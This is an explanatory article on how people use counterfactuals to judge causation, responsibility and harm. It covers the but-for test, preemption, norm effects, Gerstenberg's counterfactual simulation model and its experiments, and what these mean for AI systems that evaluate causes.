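# How people use counterfactuals to judge causation and harm, and what that means for AI evaluators

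## What does it mean to judge causation or harm counterfactually?

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some past event had been different. People use counterfactuals to decide what caused an outcome, or whether an act harmed someone, by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Lawyers and philosophers have tried to define causation by this comparison. Psychologists study how people make it, and find that people do not treat all the possible alternatives alike.

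*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case. A merry-go-round horse can bear the weight of only one child, and Suzy is riding it. The rules forbid Billy to get on, but he climbs up anyway, and the horse breaks under the two of them. People tend to say that Billy caused the horse to break.

Yet the horse would not have broken if either Billy or Suzy had stayed off it. Under what lawyers call the but-for test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, so Billy's climbing on and Suzy's ride were both causes. Answering yes about Billy is therefore correct but incomplete. Because the question is only about him, we can't tell what the same people would say about Suzy.

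The question about Billy concerns actual causation, the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome. "Smoking causes cancer" is instead a general causal law, which someone can accept without knowing what made any one patient ill.

Causal selection means picking out one of several contributing events as "the" cause, or rating it above the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives an example in which someone's flowers die while the owner is on holiday, because neither the gardener nor the Queen watered them. Either could have saved the flowers, but many people count only the gardener's failure as a cause, because watering was the gardener's job and nobody expected it of the Queen.

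What the gardener and Billy have in common is that each broke a norm, a standard that events can meet or fail to meet. The experiments deal with three kinds:

- A prescriptive norm concerns what ought to happen. The rule against Billy is one.
- A statistical norm concerns what usually happens. If there were no rule, but children hardly ever climbed onto an occupied horse, Billy would still be doing something abnormal in this sense.
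- A functional norm concerns how a thing should work. A bolt that shears under a load well within its rating violates one.

How the events combine also matters. The merry-go-round case has a conjunctive structure, in which the outcome requires all of the contributing events. In a disjunctive structure, any one of them is enough, as it would be if each child alone were too heavy for the horse.

*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025), a paper on getting language models to judge causes as people do, describes human judgment in two stages. People first find the but-for causes, and then norms and the wish to blame someone raise or lower the strength of each. This fits Billy and Suzy well as a first sketch. But it assumes that norms act on a causal judgment people have already made, which is disputed. Its first stage also has the same defects as the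 but-for test.

### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose several assassins shoot a victim at the same instant, and each shot is enough to kill him. If any one of them had not fired, the victim would still have died. The but-for test therefore implies that none of the shots caused the death, which cannot be right if the shots killed him. This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes, each sufficient, operate together. It arises in disjunctive structures when more than one of the sufficient events takes place.

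In preemption, one cause brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced. The usual example again has children named Suzy and Billy, now throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it plainly broke the bottle.

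The right answer in cases of overdetermination is open to doubt, so the philosopher David Lewis thought them poor tests of a theory. Preemption has been a more serious problem for the counterfactual approach, because the right answer is clear. Lewis first tried to save the approach by linking cause to effect through a chain of intermediate events, each of which depends on the one before. This also fails in the rock-throwing case. Once Suzy's rock is in the air, Billy's is also on its way, so the shattering depends on neither her throw nor her rock in mid-flight.

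A later repair changes which facts one holds fixed. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026), which still uses the two rock-throwers as its standard case of preemption, holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, then removes Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so her throw counts as a cause. Billy's throw does not count as a cause under the same procedure. The repair works here, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that no agreed account, formal or psychological, yet handles every case of either kind.

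### Harm, responsibility and blame

Under what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an act harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Purshouse (2016), in *A Defence of the Counterfactual Account of Harm*, credits the best-known version of this account to the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, formulates it in terms of possible worlds. An event is harmful overall for a person if and only if it leaves them worse off than they are in the closest possible world where it does not occur. The "closest" world is the one that departs least from what actually happened.

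On this account, Billy harmed the owner of the merry-go-round, whose broken horse would otherwise be intact. But the definition shares a weakness with the but-for test. If a vandal would have smashed the same horse a minute later, the owner would have been about as badly off without Billy, so the definition seems to imply that Billy did no harm.

Experiments on how people judge causation and harm often fail to separate four questions that can have different answers: what caused the outcome, who is responsible for it, who is to blame, and who was harmed.

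Responsibility usually depends on an agent's state of mind as well as what the agent brought about. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, describes an animation in which a red figure tries to reach a star in time while a blue figure tries to stop it. A block already stands in red's way, so red would have failed without any interference. Participants still held blue responsible for the failure, because blue meant to hinder red. Some formal work uses "responsibility" in a much narrower sense. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Suzy's throw at the bottle has a responsibility of 1/2. The 2 counts the one event removed (her throw) and the one fact held fixed (Billy's miss), so the value would be the same if she had thrown by accident.

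Blame also requires that the person did wrong and had no adequate excuse. If Billy is four and cannot read the sign, he still helped break the horse by climbing on, but few people would blame him much. The law uses separate counterfactuals for causation and blame. The but-for test removes the defendant's action, while the reasonable person test, as Gerstenberg describes it, replaces the defendant with a reasonable person in the same situation to see how that person would have acted.

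Harm, finally, is a fact about the victim. A storm that wrecks the merry-go-round harms its owner, and there is nobody to hold responsible.

The four overlap in everyday speech, which creates a problem for research. A participant who thinks Billy behaved badly, but is asked only "Did Billy cause the horse to break?", may say yes to express that opinion.

### Where the research came from

The idea that ordinary people select causes by looking for what is abnormal entered the modern debate largely through law. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts rely on the same causal distinctions as everyone else. Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law* (1992) that they were most concerned with how only some of the factors necessary for an outcome count as causes for the purposes of legal responsibility. Oxygen is necessary for a fire, but arson investigators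 don't name it as the cause. Hart and Honoré made this distinction using two main principles, abnormality and choice. Billy's act is a good candidate for a cause under both, since he broke a rule and did so voluntarily. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, compared the two principles with recent experimental psychology and judged them well supported by the evidence.

Lewis, by contrast, wanted to say what causation is, and in 1973 he did so with counterfactuals, to which he had just given a precise meaning. If A is possible, "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world where both A and C hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds without C. One event then depends causally on a second, distinct event if both occurred and the first would not have occurred without the second. Lewis held the past fixed until just before the imagined change.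 This rules out reasoning that if Billy had stayed off the horse, he must have been a more obedient child, and that his whole afternoon would have gone differently.

Lewis did not want to rank causes. He thought the Queen's failure to water the flowers was as much a cause of their death as the gardener's, and that mentioning hers sounds absurd only because it is irrelevant to most conversations. He therefore treated Hart and Honoré's problem, why people name one necessary factor and pass over another, as a problem about conversation and explanation. It is still an open question whether causation and explanation should be separated in this way.

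In 1982, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge a situation by imagining it and seeing how easily they can reach a different ending. They called this mental shortcut the simulation heuristic. Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory, from 1986, holds that an event brings its own alternatives to mind, and that people find it easier to replace something exceptional with something normal than the reverse. This gives a reason to expect the verdict on Billy, because it is easier to picture him obeying the rule than to picture Suzy giving up a ride she was entitled to.

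More recent researchers tend to see simulation as a basic part of causal reasoning rather than a shortcut. They define counterfactual simulation as using a mental model to work out how a situation would have turned out if one element had been removed or changed. The person reasoning also has to decide what to keep the same. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who took the bus and was late for work wonders what would have happened if they had cycled. They should imagine a different route but the same weather.

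### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence comes from very short stories, which researchers call vignettes. Experimenters randomly assign participants either to versions of a story that differ in one detail or to questions about different events in the same story. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, describe an experiment by Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe that, unlike the merry-go-round story, includes a question about each of the two contributing events. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time. The machine is designed so that the black wire touches the battery and the red wire stays elsewhere. One day both wires touch it, and the machine short-circuits. Each participant rated their agreement with one statement, either that the red wire's contact caused the short circuit or that the black wire's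 did, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

The mean rating was 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black. The two wires make the same physical contribution, so this is an example of a norm effect, the change in an event's causal rating when it breaks a norm while the physical contributions stay fixed. The black wire's rating is perhaps more surprising, because it is well below the middle of the scale. Participants leaned towards denying that the black wire's contact caused the short circuit, even though the short circuit could not have happened without it. People are also unlikely to feel moral anger at a wire, so the result is evidence against explaining the verdict on Billy by disapproval alone.

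Vignettes have the drawback that the text often tells readers what would have happened otherwise, as when the wire story states that one wire is not enough. Video clips make viewers work it out. In the studies that Gerstenberg reviews, participants watch two balls collide, after which one rolls through a gate or misses it. One group rates, from 0 to 100, whether the first ball caused the second to go through. A separate group rates whether the second ball would have missed if the first had not been there. Because no participant answers both questions, a match between the two sets of ratings cannot come from people trying to be consistent. Video has also let researchers ask about events that have not happened yet. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* reports four experiments in which people more often selected the norm-violating factor as the cause of a future outcome too.

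Random assignment gives good grounds for concluding that the altered detail produced the difference in ratings, but it doesn't explain why. A mean of 4.9 might reflect a widespread feeling that the red wire was a moderately strong cause, general uncertainty, or a split between people who fully agreed and people who did not. Splits are common. Nie and colleagues gave 144 causal stories from published experiments to 25 people each, and on 46 of the stories neither yes nor no got more than 60 percent of the answers. Participants also report whether they would apply the word "caused" to a case, and, as Sytsma and colleagues point out, it takes a further inference to reach a claim about their concept of causation. Much of the disagreement over norm effects is about that inference, since few doubt the ratings.

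### Why an AI evaluator needs a notion of cause

An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges actions or outcomes. It might predict whether a plan will harm someone, grade another model's behaviour, or find what caused a failure.

Each of these tasks involves some notion of cause, whether or not the designers chose one, and different notions can give different answers. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) includes an answer by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, to a puzzle much like the merry-go-round. A circuit breaker fails if three lamps are on at once. Carol and Bob may use their lamps, Jim may not use his on Thursdays, and on a Thursday all three switch on their lamps at eight o'clock. The model reasoned that Carol and Bob did not cause the failure because they had permission. In the next step it attributed the failure to all three people turning on their lamps,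 then predicted that most people would say Jim caused it.

That may well be what people would say, but the step about Carol and Bob is wrong by the but-for test as an explanation of why the breaker failed. The power would have stayed on if Carol had left her lamp off, just as it would have if Jim had obeyed the rule. An electrician who relied on that step would be misled.

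## Do people simulate what would have happened?

An electrician can test whether the breaker would have held without Carol's lamp by switching on only the other two. Most questions about actual causation can't be tested this way because the event can't be repeated. One proposal, similar to Kahneman and Tversky's simulation heuristic, is that people imagine the event again with something removed. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, expressed this idea in equations and tested it on people's judgments about billiard balls.

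The main rival theory is that people judge causation from seeing one object push another, without having to imagine what would have happened otherwise. Colliding balls are useful for testing the two theories because an experimenter can change what would have happened while keeping what actually happens the same.

### How the model works

In the counterfactual simulation model, an observer judges causation using a mental model of the scene. Gerstenberg and colleagues assume that people's grasp of everyday physics resembles a video game's physics engine, the software that calculates how solid objects move and bounce. The observer removes the candidate cause from the mental model, keeps everything else the same, and runs the scene forward to see how it ends.

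Nobody can know exactly how the altered scene would have ended, so the model adds noise. Once the imagined events diverge from the actual ones, it turns the moving ball by a small random angle at every time step. Running the scene many times gives a range of endings and a probability for each. The researchers choose the typical size of the turns to match what participants say would have happened, then use the same value to predict what participants say about causes.

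Suppose ball A struck ball B and B went through a gate, but in 100 simulations of the scene without A, B goes through only 20 times. The outcome is different in the other 80, so A scores 0.8 as what the researchers call a whether-cause. If B had actually missed the gate, the same simulations would give A a score of only 0.2 for preventing B from going in, since B would probably have missed anyway.

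In symbols, C is the candidate cause, e is the actual outcome, e′ is the outcome in the imagined scene, and S is everything that actually happened:

whether(C → e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(C))

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is the but-for test with a probability in place of a yes or no.

A cause can also affect how an outcome comes about. To capture this, the model shifts the candidate's starting position very slightly instead of removing it. It also describes the outcome in fine detail, written Δe, which includes exactly where and when the ball arrived:

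how(C → Δe) = P(Δe′ ≠ Δe | S, change(C))

A is a how-cause if a slight shift in its position would have changed where or when B arrived. In the model, this is a binary property.

The other two aspects alter the rival candidates before applying the whether test to C:

sufficient(C → e) = whether(C → e), after removing all the other candidates

robust(C → e) = whether(C → e), after slightly changing all the other candidates

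A cause is sufficient if it would have made a difference to the outcome on its own, and robust if it would still have made a difference in somewhat different circumstances. For example, a golfer's putt is a robust cause if the ball would have gone in even if the wind had shifted.

Before any of these scores count, the candidate must pass an entry test. The model removes it and computes the probability that the finely described outcome would have changed at all. This probability, which the researchers call difference-making, multiplies the rest:

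responsibility(C → e) = α + difference × (β₁ × whether + β₂ × how + β₃ × sufficient + β₄ × robust)

Here α is a baseline rating, and each β is the weight of one aspect. The theory implies that no aspect should lower a rating, but it doesn't set the weights in advance. The researchers estimate the weights from the ratings they want to explain, which gives the model some freedom to fit them.

### The rival view and a test against it

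Process theories of causation require a continuous physical process that transfers something, such as force or momentum, from cause to effect. The psychologist Phillip Wolff developed a psychological version called the force dynamics model. It treats a causal event as an interaction between an agent and the patient it acts on. The directions of their forces determine which verb describes the event, such as "cause," "enable" or "prevent."

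Gerstenberg and colleagues explain Wolff's scheme with a toy boat on a pool. If fans blow the boat off its path and into a cone in the water, they "caused" it to hit the cone. If the boat was already heading for the cone and the fans blew from behind, they "enabled" it to get there. Across several experiments, the scheme accurately predicted which of these words participants chose.

In Wolff's model, people judge causation in simple cases directly from the forces and don't need the counterfactual. The model also allows that someone who knows the forces can work out what the boat would have done without the fans.

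The gate experiment described earlier can't establish whether people simulate what would have happened. One group of 41 people judged causation and another group of 41 judged the counterfactual, and their average ratings were almost perfectly correlated across 18 clips (r = 0.96). But each clip also showed a different collision, so a good enough theory based only on what actually happened might have predicted the causal ratings as well.

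In the next experiment, Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore made pairs of clips with identical collisions. In both clips of one pair, A knocks B off its path and B misses the gate. A brick stands where it would have blocked B even without A in one clip, and out of the way in the other. Nothing touches the brick in either clip. Other pairs used a teleport that would have carried B through the gate if it was switched on. A always diverts B before B reaches the teleport, so the teleport doesn't change what participants see happen either.

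The experiment's 82 participants rated A's role on a scale from "prevented" through "neither" to "caused". They judged that A prevented B from going through the gate when B's path was otherwise clear, but not when the brick would have blocked it. The teleport had the same kind of effect, although people have no everyday experience of teleports. How narrowly B actually hit or missed the gate made little or no difference to the ratings.

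The noise also brought the simulation closer to people's judgments. With a typical turn of 0.9 degrees at each step, its predictions correlated at 0.96 with participants' counterfactual ratings. Without noise, the correlation was 0.86, because the simulation gave definite predictions for close calls that people found hard.

This is strong evidence against any theory on which only the actual motions matter. It is less clear that people consider counterfactuals without prompting. Every participant answered both causal and counterfactual questions. Those who answered the counterfactual questions first were shown after each answer what would really have happened, and their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.99. For those who judged causation first, before hearing anything about counterfactuals, the correlation was still high at 0.92, but they gave A somewhat more credit in three clips where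 B went in and would have gone in anyway. They may have been less sure what would have happened otherwise, or they may have paid more attention to the push.

### When removing the cause is not enough

When there is only one candidate cause, the whether test is nearly enough to explain people's judgments. The hard cases for the but-for test involve at least two candidate causes, so the last experiment used two candidate balls, A and B, and a target ball, E. For each of 32 clips, 41 participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible A and B were for E going through the gate or missing it. Another 80 people judged what would have happened without one of the balls. Ratings were very similar in a replication where participants judged whether each ball "caused" or "prevented" the outcome, rather than how responsible it was.

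The table shows the model's scores for one or both balls in four of the clips. The last column is calculated from the weights Gerstenberg and colleagues estimated: a baseline of about 11, plus up to 29 points for whether-causation, 25 for how-causation and 32 for sufficiency.

| Clip | Ball | Difference | Whether | How | Sufficient | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both balls needed | A | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 | 66 |
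| Overdetermination | A | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 68 |
| Double prevention | B | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Preemption | A (arrives first) | 1 | 0.23 | 1 | 1 | 75 |
| Preemption | B (the backup) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

In the overdetermination clip, A and B strike E at the same instant, and either alone would have sent it through the gate. E would still go in without A, so A's whether score is almost zero. But A affects exactly how E travels, and it would have been enough without B, so its sufficient score is high. In the clip where E needs both balls, A's whether score is high and its sufficient score is low. Participants gave similarly high ratings in the two clips, which the model can reproduce only by counting sufficiency as well as necessity.

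Double prevention means removing something that would have blocked the outcome. Ball E rolls towards the gate, A is on course to knock it aside, and B knocks A out of the way. E would probably have missed without B, so B is a whether-cause. But nothing touches E, and a slight shift in B's position would leave E's path unchanged, so B is not a how-cause. B's average rating was low, but some participants rated it near zero and others rated it highly. The model can explain this split if the low raters care mainly about how an outcome comes about and the high raters care mainly about whether it does. Alternatively, some participants may have misjudged whether A would have hit E.

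Across all 32 clips, the model with only whether-causation correlated with the ratings at 0.61. Adding how-causation raised this to 0.82, and adding sufficiency raised it to 0.87. The researchers left out robust-causation because its scores in these clips were almost the same as the whether scores, so the experiment doesn't test it. A comparison model built from ten visible features of the clips, such as speed, contact and changes of direction, reached 0.77.

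By far the most important of those ten features was whether force passed from the candidate to the target. It matched the how-causation score in every clip, so the experiment can't show whether people imagine a slightly shifted ball or just notice that force has reached the target. A defender of process theories could accept the how score as a measure of force. The distinctive evidence for counterfactuals comes from the whether and sufficient scores, and from the brick and the teleport.

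The model does worst on preemption, where ball A knocks E through the gate just before B would have. Almost everyone rated A close to the maximum and B at zero, with far less disagreement than in the other clips. The model gives A about 75, because A loses points for not being a whether-cause. It seems odd that people ignore whether-causation here when they care about it nearly everywhere else.

Gerstenberg and colleagues admit they have no full solution. They consider the idea that people delete from the scene anything that played no part in the outcome, including the backup ball. Ball A would then be a whether-cause after all. But the brick played no part either, and its position affected people's ratings, which couldn't have happened if they had deleted it. They suggest that people might delete only unused causes, such as the backup ball, and keep unused obstacles, such as the brick. This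 would fit both results, but they don't derive it from anything else in the theory.

### Evidence from eye movements

Matching ratings show that people reach the verdicts simulation would give, but not that they reach them by simulating. In *Eye-tracking causality* (2017), Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues sought more direct evidence by recording where people looked as they watched two balls, A and B, collide. Afterwards, one group had to say whether A caused B to go through the gate or prevented it. A second group had to say whether B would have gone through without A, and a third had to say only how clearly B had gone through or missed.

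The researchers measured what share of people's rapid eye movements before the collision landed near the path B would have taken if A had not been there. The share was 22 percent in the counterfactual group and 23 percent in the causal group, but only 6 percent in the group that judged the actual outcome. Nobody had mentioned counterfactuals to the causal group. People in that group looked along this hypothetical path more often when it was unclear where B would have ended up, which makes sense if they were trying to work that out.

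The researchers recruited 40 people and analysed only 30, ten for each question, keeping those with the least missing data. Among the ten who judged causation, the model better fitted the ratings of people who looked more at the counterfactual path. The correlation was 0.79, but with so few people it could easily be too high. Participants also knew their question in advance and saw each clip twice. The study shows that a causal question leads people to look along the counterfactual path, as they would if they were simulating it, but not that they would do so without being asked.

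Timing is also a problem. A look at B's future path before the collision is a forecast, because nothing has yet happened that could have gone differently. Gerstenberg and colleagues concede that these looks are, strictly speaking, hypothetical. They reply that people needed the answer later, and the best way to get it was to follow B's path while B was still on it. Krasich, O'Neill and De Brigard (2022), in *Eye-tracking mental simulation during retrospective causal reasoning*, were still concerned that eye movements towards moving objects might reflect ordinary anticipation, so they tested people after the event instead.

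In one study, 41 participants played a game in which they controlled either a ball or a goalkeeper and chose to move left or right. After watching the result, they looked at a blank screen while following a prompt to remember what had happened, to imagine having moved the other way, or to think about how their move had caused the result. People tend to move their eyes over a remembered scene much as they did over the real one, so their eye movements on the blank screen could indicate what they were picturing. When players who controlled the ball thought about how their move had caused the result, they looked more at the places where the objects would have gone after the opposite move than they did when remembering. This happened after both goals and misses.

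Anticipation can't explain those looks, since the play was over and the screen was empty. But the same people had to imagine the opposite move on other trials, and this may have led them to think of the alternative. They also gave high causal ratings whatever the result, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether more simulation goes with stronger or weaker judgments.

### Forecasts made beforehand and judgments made afterwards

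The timing problem reflects a difference between two questions. People can answer the hypothetical question, "Would B go through the gate if A weren't there?", before the collision. When they answer the counterfactual question, "Would B have gone through if A hadn't been there?", they can also draw on everything that happened later. The two questions have the same answer in most of the billiard clips.

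Gerstenberg (2022), in *What would have happened?*, separated judgments made beforehand from judgments made afterwards by putting a block in front of the gate. The block moved during some clips and stayed still in others. Suppose it starts in B's way. Someone who answers beforehand will probably say that B would not get through. If the block then moves aside, someone who answers afterwards can say that B would have got through. Participants in the first experiment made one kind of judgment or the other, and the two differed as intended. A noisy physical simulation accurately predicted both.

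In the second experiment, participants judged whether A caused B to go through the gate. Their ratings closely followed the counterfactual judgments, while the hypothetical judgments did not predict them. As the earlier eye movements suggest, people may well begin by forecasting B's path, but they can't rely on that forecast alone, because their causal judgments take account of what the block did next.

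### Omissions, towers, decisions and causal verbs

Force theories have particular trouble with omissions, since something that doesn't happen transfers no force. In one case that Gerstenberg reviews, B rolls through the gate and A never touches it. To determine whether B went through because A didn't hit it, the model simulates the missing collision. The answer is yes if A would probably have knocked B off course. Wolff and his colleagues later extended their own theory to omissions with "virtual forces", which would have been present if something had been different. They thereby brought counterfactuals into the theory, but still held that simple cases don't need them.

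Omissions are also hard for the simulation model to handle. Gerstenberg and colleagues prefer to remove objects because a ball can be absent in only one way, so the result is well defined. But A could have hit B in many ways, some of which would have left B on course for the gate. The answer therefore depends on which collisions people imagine.

The model also applies to scenes in which nothing moves. Participants looked at a pile of blocks on a table and rated how responsible one block was for the others staying on the table. Another group said how many blocks would fall if that one were removed. The more blocks the second group expected to fall, the more responsible the first group rated the block. Visible features, such as the height of the pile, predicted the ratings less well. Removing the block would make a difference even though it doesn't seem to push the others towards an outcome.

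Applying the model to decisions requires replacing the physics engine with a model of how agents plan and move. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2022), in *That was close! A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about decisions*, showed participants an agent that chose a path to a goal. Some participants made hypothetical judgments, made in advance, about whether the agent would succeed on a certain path. Others made counterfactual judgments, made afterwards, about whether it would have succeeded on a different path. In a second experiment, participants judged whether the agent succeeded or failed because of the path it took. As with the moving block, counterfactual judgments explained these causal judgments better than hypothetical judgments did. Researchers have also used the model for cases where one agent helps or hinders another.

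Beller and Gerstenberg used the model to define causal verbs. As Gerstenberg summarises their account, a candidate "affected" an outcome if it was a whether-cause, a how-cause or both. It "enabled" the outcome if it was a whether-cause, and "caused" it if it was both a whether-cause and a how-cause. Because anything that caused an outcome also enabled and affected it, the account adds a theory of how speakers choose between these words. A listener who hears only "affected" expects that "caused" didn't fit, since the speaker could otherwise have used the stronger word. With this addition, the model accurately predicted which expression participants thought best described a clip, and what they inferred about an event from someone else's description of it.

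The two theories disagree about some simple cases. Suppose E is already rolling towards the gate, and A bumps it from behind so that it arrives sooner. In the force dynamics model, A enabled E to go in, because their forces point the same way. In the simulation model, A only affected the outcome, because E would have gone in anyway. But the simulation definitions also seem to imply that the ball that gets there first in a case of preemption only affected the outcome, and that Suzy's rock only affected the shattering of the bottle, although few people would describe either event that way.

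### What the force view still explains

Some evidence counts against simulation. In a long series of experiments with adults and children from several cultures, the psychologist Thomas Shultz found that a plausible mechanism strongly influenced causal judgments, while information about dependence, such as the timing of events, had little effect. People's near-certain judgments in preemption cases also seem more likely to come from tracing the push than from imagining a ball removed.

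A later experiment by Chang suggests the opposite. A toy train knocks over a house of cards, either because someone pushes the train or because someone opens a barrier that would have stopped it. Only the push transmits force to the train. Gerstenberg and colleagues report that the ratings did not differ between these two cases, but did depend on whether a second train would have knocked the cards over anyway.

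This seems to conflict with the billiard clips, where removing an obstacle got a low rating on average. One possible reason is that Chang's cases involved an agent's action, and agents, unlike balls, can intend an outcome. Gerstenberg notes that people are more likely to say that someone who removes an obstacle caused the outcome if that person intended it.

Supporters of the force view can also appeal to perception. When one ball strikes another and the second moves off, people seem to see the causing without working anything out. This impression changes after repeated exposure to such collisions in one part of the visual field, which suggests that it arises early in visual processing. But it can differ from people's considered judgments. Wolff and Shepard showed participants an animation in which a person hits a fire hydrant and, at the same moment, the lights of a town go out. Nearly everyone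 said they had briefly felt that the blow caused the blackout, but most said they ultimately concluded it had not.

Gerstenberg and colleagues raise the possibility that perception may involve a very short simulation. If a stationary ball had not been struck, it would have stayed where the observer had just seen it. But the hydrant result fits equally well with two separate processes: a quick impression based on contact and timing, and a slower judgment that uses what people know about hydrants and power supplies.

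They also reply, more generally, that the two sides have divided up the evidence wrongly. Critics of counterfactual theories usually attack the whether test alone, which does fail by itself. Once the theory includes how-causation, it can explain why people care about mechanisms. This is a fair defence of counterfactual theories, but making it means accepting much of what process theorists wanted, that the physical route from cause to effect matters in its own right. The experiments rule out a theory in which only the route matters, but they don't settle whether people follow the route by simulating small changes to it or simply by seeing it.

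### From billiard balls to stories about people

*Thinking Structurally*, a paper on how people explain inequality, describes robust evidence that people reason counterfactually about the causes of everyday events and social problems, as well as physical events such as billiard collisions. It is harder to say whether they do this by running a detailed simulation, and whether the same aspects of causation matter in all these cases.

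A simulation can't be more accurate than the mental model behind it. Participants can predict a rolling ball's path with only about a degree of noise, but few people have a similarly accurate model of an economy. Gerstenberg and colleagues say their model can't be used to determine whether the fall of Lehman Brothers caused the financial crisis without an accurate causal model of the financial system. Gerstenberg suggests that people cope with complicated cases by simulating them more abstractly, but he considers how they choose the level of abstraction an open question.

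It is also less clear what to change in the counterfactual when the cause is a person. With a ball, the obvious change is to remove it. If a driver hits a pedestrian, one could imagine that the driver had stayed at home, driven more slowly, paid more attention, or been a different, more careful person. Each alternative could give a different answer, and the model has no rule for choosing among them.

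Experiments with written stories have sometimes found that people's counterfactual and causal judgments differ. David Mandel asked participants what would have had to be different to undo an outcome, and they named events that were necessary for it. When he asked for the cause, they named events that were sufficient in the circumstances. Gerstenberg and colleagues' account is consistent with this finding, because its test for sufficient causation is also counterfactual. But asking only what would have happened otherwise is a poor way to predict what people will call the cause of a story's ending.

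The model's most serious gap is that it doesn't account for norms. In the merry-go-round story, Billy and Suzy are both whether-causes, each adds weight and so affects how the horse breaks, and neither is sufficient. The model therefore gives both children the same score, as it does the red and black wires, so it can't explain why people single out Billy and the red wire.

Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out expectations about what normally happens or ought to happen. Their clips didn't require such expectations, because a candidate ball was equally likely to cause the outcome, prevent it or make no difference, so no ball's behaviour was abnormal. The researchers suggest teaching participants that one ball usually sends the target through the gate and another usually keeps it out, then showing a clip in which the two send it through together. If people gave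 the second ball more credit, that would be a norm effect in a setting with no story, rule or person to disapprove of.

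## When do people single out the abnormal event as the cause?

The best-known evidence that norms affect causal judgments about people is the pen case, which Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published in 2008. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens anyway, despite the receptionist's repeated emails. One morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to take a message, but no pens are left.

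Knobe and Fraser asked 18 undergraduates to rate how far they agreed with two separate statements, that Professor Smith caused the problem and that the assistant did. Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism* reports that, on average, the students agreed with the first and disagreed with the second. The philosopher Julia Driver had suggested that people might pick out rule-breakers only because breaking rules is unusual. That can't explain this result, because professors in this department typically take pens too, even though it's against the rules.

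Eighteen students is a small sample, but Bebb and Beebee list more than a dozen later studies that found the same pattern, some with the pen case and others with new stories. They call this one of the most robust findings in experimental philosophy. One study on their list, by Alicke, Rose and Bloom, failed to replicate in a 2018 attempt, according to FORRT's *Causation, Norm Violation, and Culpable Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

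Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, ran a much larger experiment with a similar story. Alice and Zoe work for a company whose central computer sends an empty email to a nonexistent address whenever two people are logged in at once. Nobody knows it does this. One morning both women log in at nine. The researchers asked who caused the email to be sent, and participants could answer Alice, Zoe, both, neither or not sure. When the story mentioned no rule, 81.5 percent said both. When company policy allowed only Alice to log in during the morning, so that someone would always be free to answer the phone, 74 of 92 participants named Zoe alone. An empty email does no damage, so people can single out the rule-breaker as the cause even when nothing bad has happened.

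### Which departures from normal matter

The rule seems essential to the pen case. When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose removed it from the story in *Two types of typicality* (2012), the ratings that 183 participants gave the professor and the assistant did not differ significantly.

Their results for statistical norms were less expected. Changing whether professors or assistants usually took pens had no significant effect on the ratings, with or without the rule. The researchers then changed the two individuals' habits. In one version, Professor Smith rarely takes a pen, while the assistant, John, takes one almost every time he passes the desk. Participants rated John as more of a cause, although he was allowed to take pens and Smith was not. Acting out of character made someone seem less of a cause, which is the opposite of the usual norm effect.

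Readers might have assumed that John, with his habit, had taken several pens by the time the receptionist needed one, so the researchers rewrote the story to remove the delay. People still gave higher ratings to habitual pen-takers. They also did so in a final study, in which 760 people read about the habits of both the groups and the individuals.

The result is different for physical objects. In one experiment in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, 211 participants watched five videos of balls and a paddle before a test video. Half saw the balls never collide and the paddle never move. The other half saw the balls always collide and the paddle always move to block them. In the test video, the balls collided and the paddle stayed still. Participants who had never seen a collision before were more likely to choose the collision as the cause, while those who had always seen the paddle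 move were more likely to choose its lack of movement.

The contrast may arise because people can learn only how likely a collision was from a ball's record, but can also learn something about a person from that person's habits. Sytsma and colleagues had predicted their results by assuming that people hold a habitual risk-taker more responsible when something finally goes wrong. People therefore don't always single out the statistically unusual action as the cause.

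People give higher causal ratings to things that violate functional norms, just as they do to things that violate rules. The short-circuiting machine is one example, and Kominsky and Phillips found a similar preference for naming malfunctioning objects as causes.

### What happens to the other cause

The assistant did the same thing as the professor, yet participants tended to deny that the assistant caused the problem. Testing whether the professor's offence lowered the assistant's rating requires a comparison with a story in which nobody breaks a rule. Kominsky and colleagues made such comparisons in 2015 and found that one person's causal rating falls when someone else violates a norm. This effect is supersession, which they called "causal superseding".

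In both versions of the story about Alice and Zoe, Alice logs in at nine. At least 81 percent of participants named her as a cause when there was no rule, almost always together with Zoe, but only about 15 percent did when Zoe broke the rule. Participants could still have answered "both", so the question didn't force them to leave Alice out.

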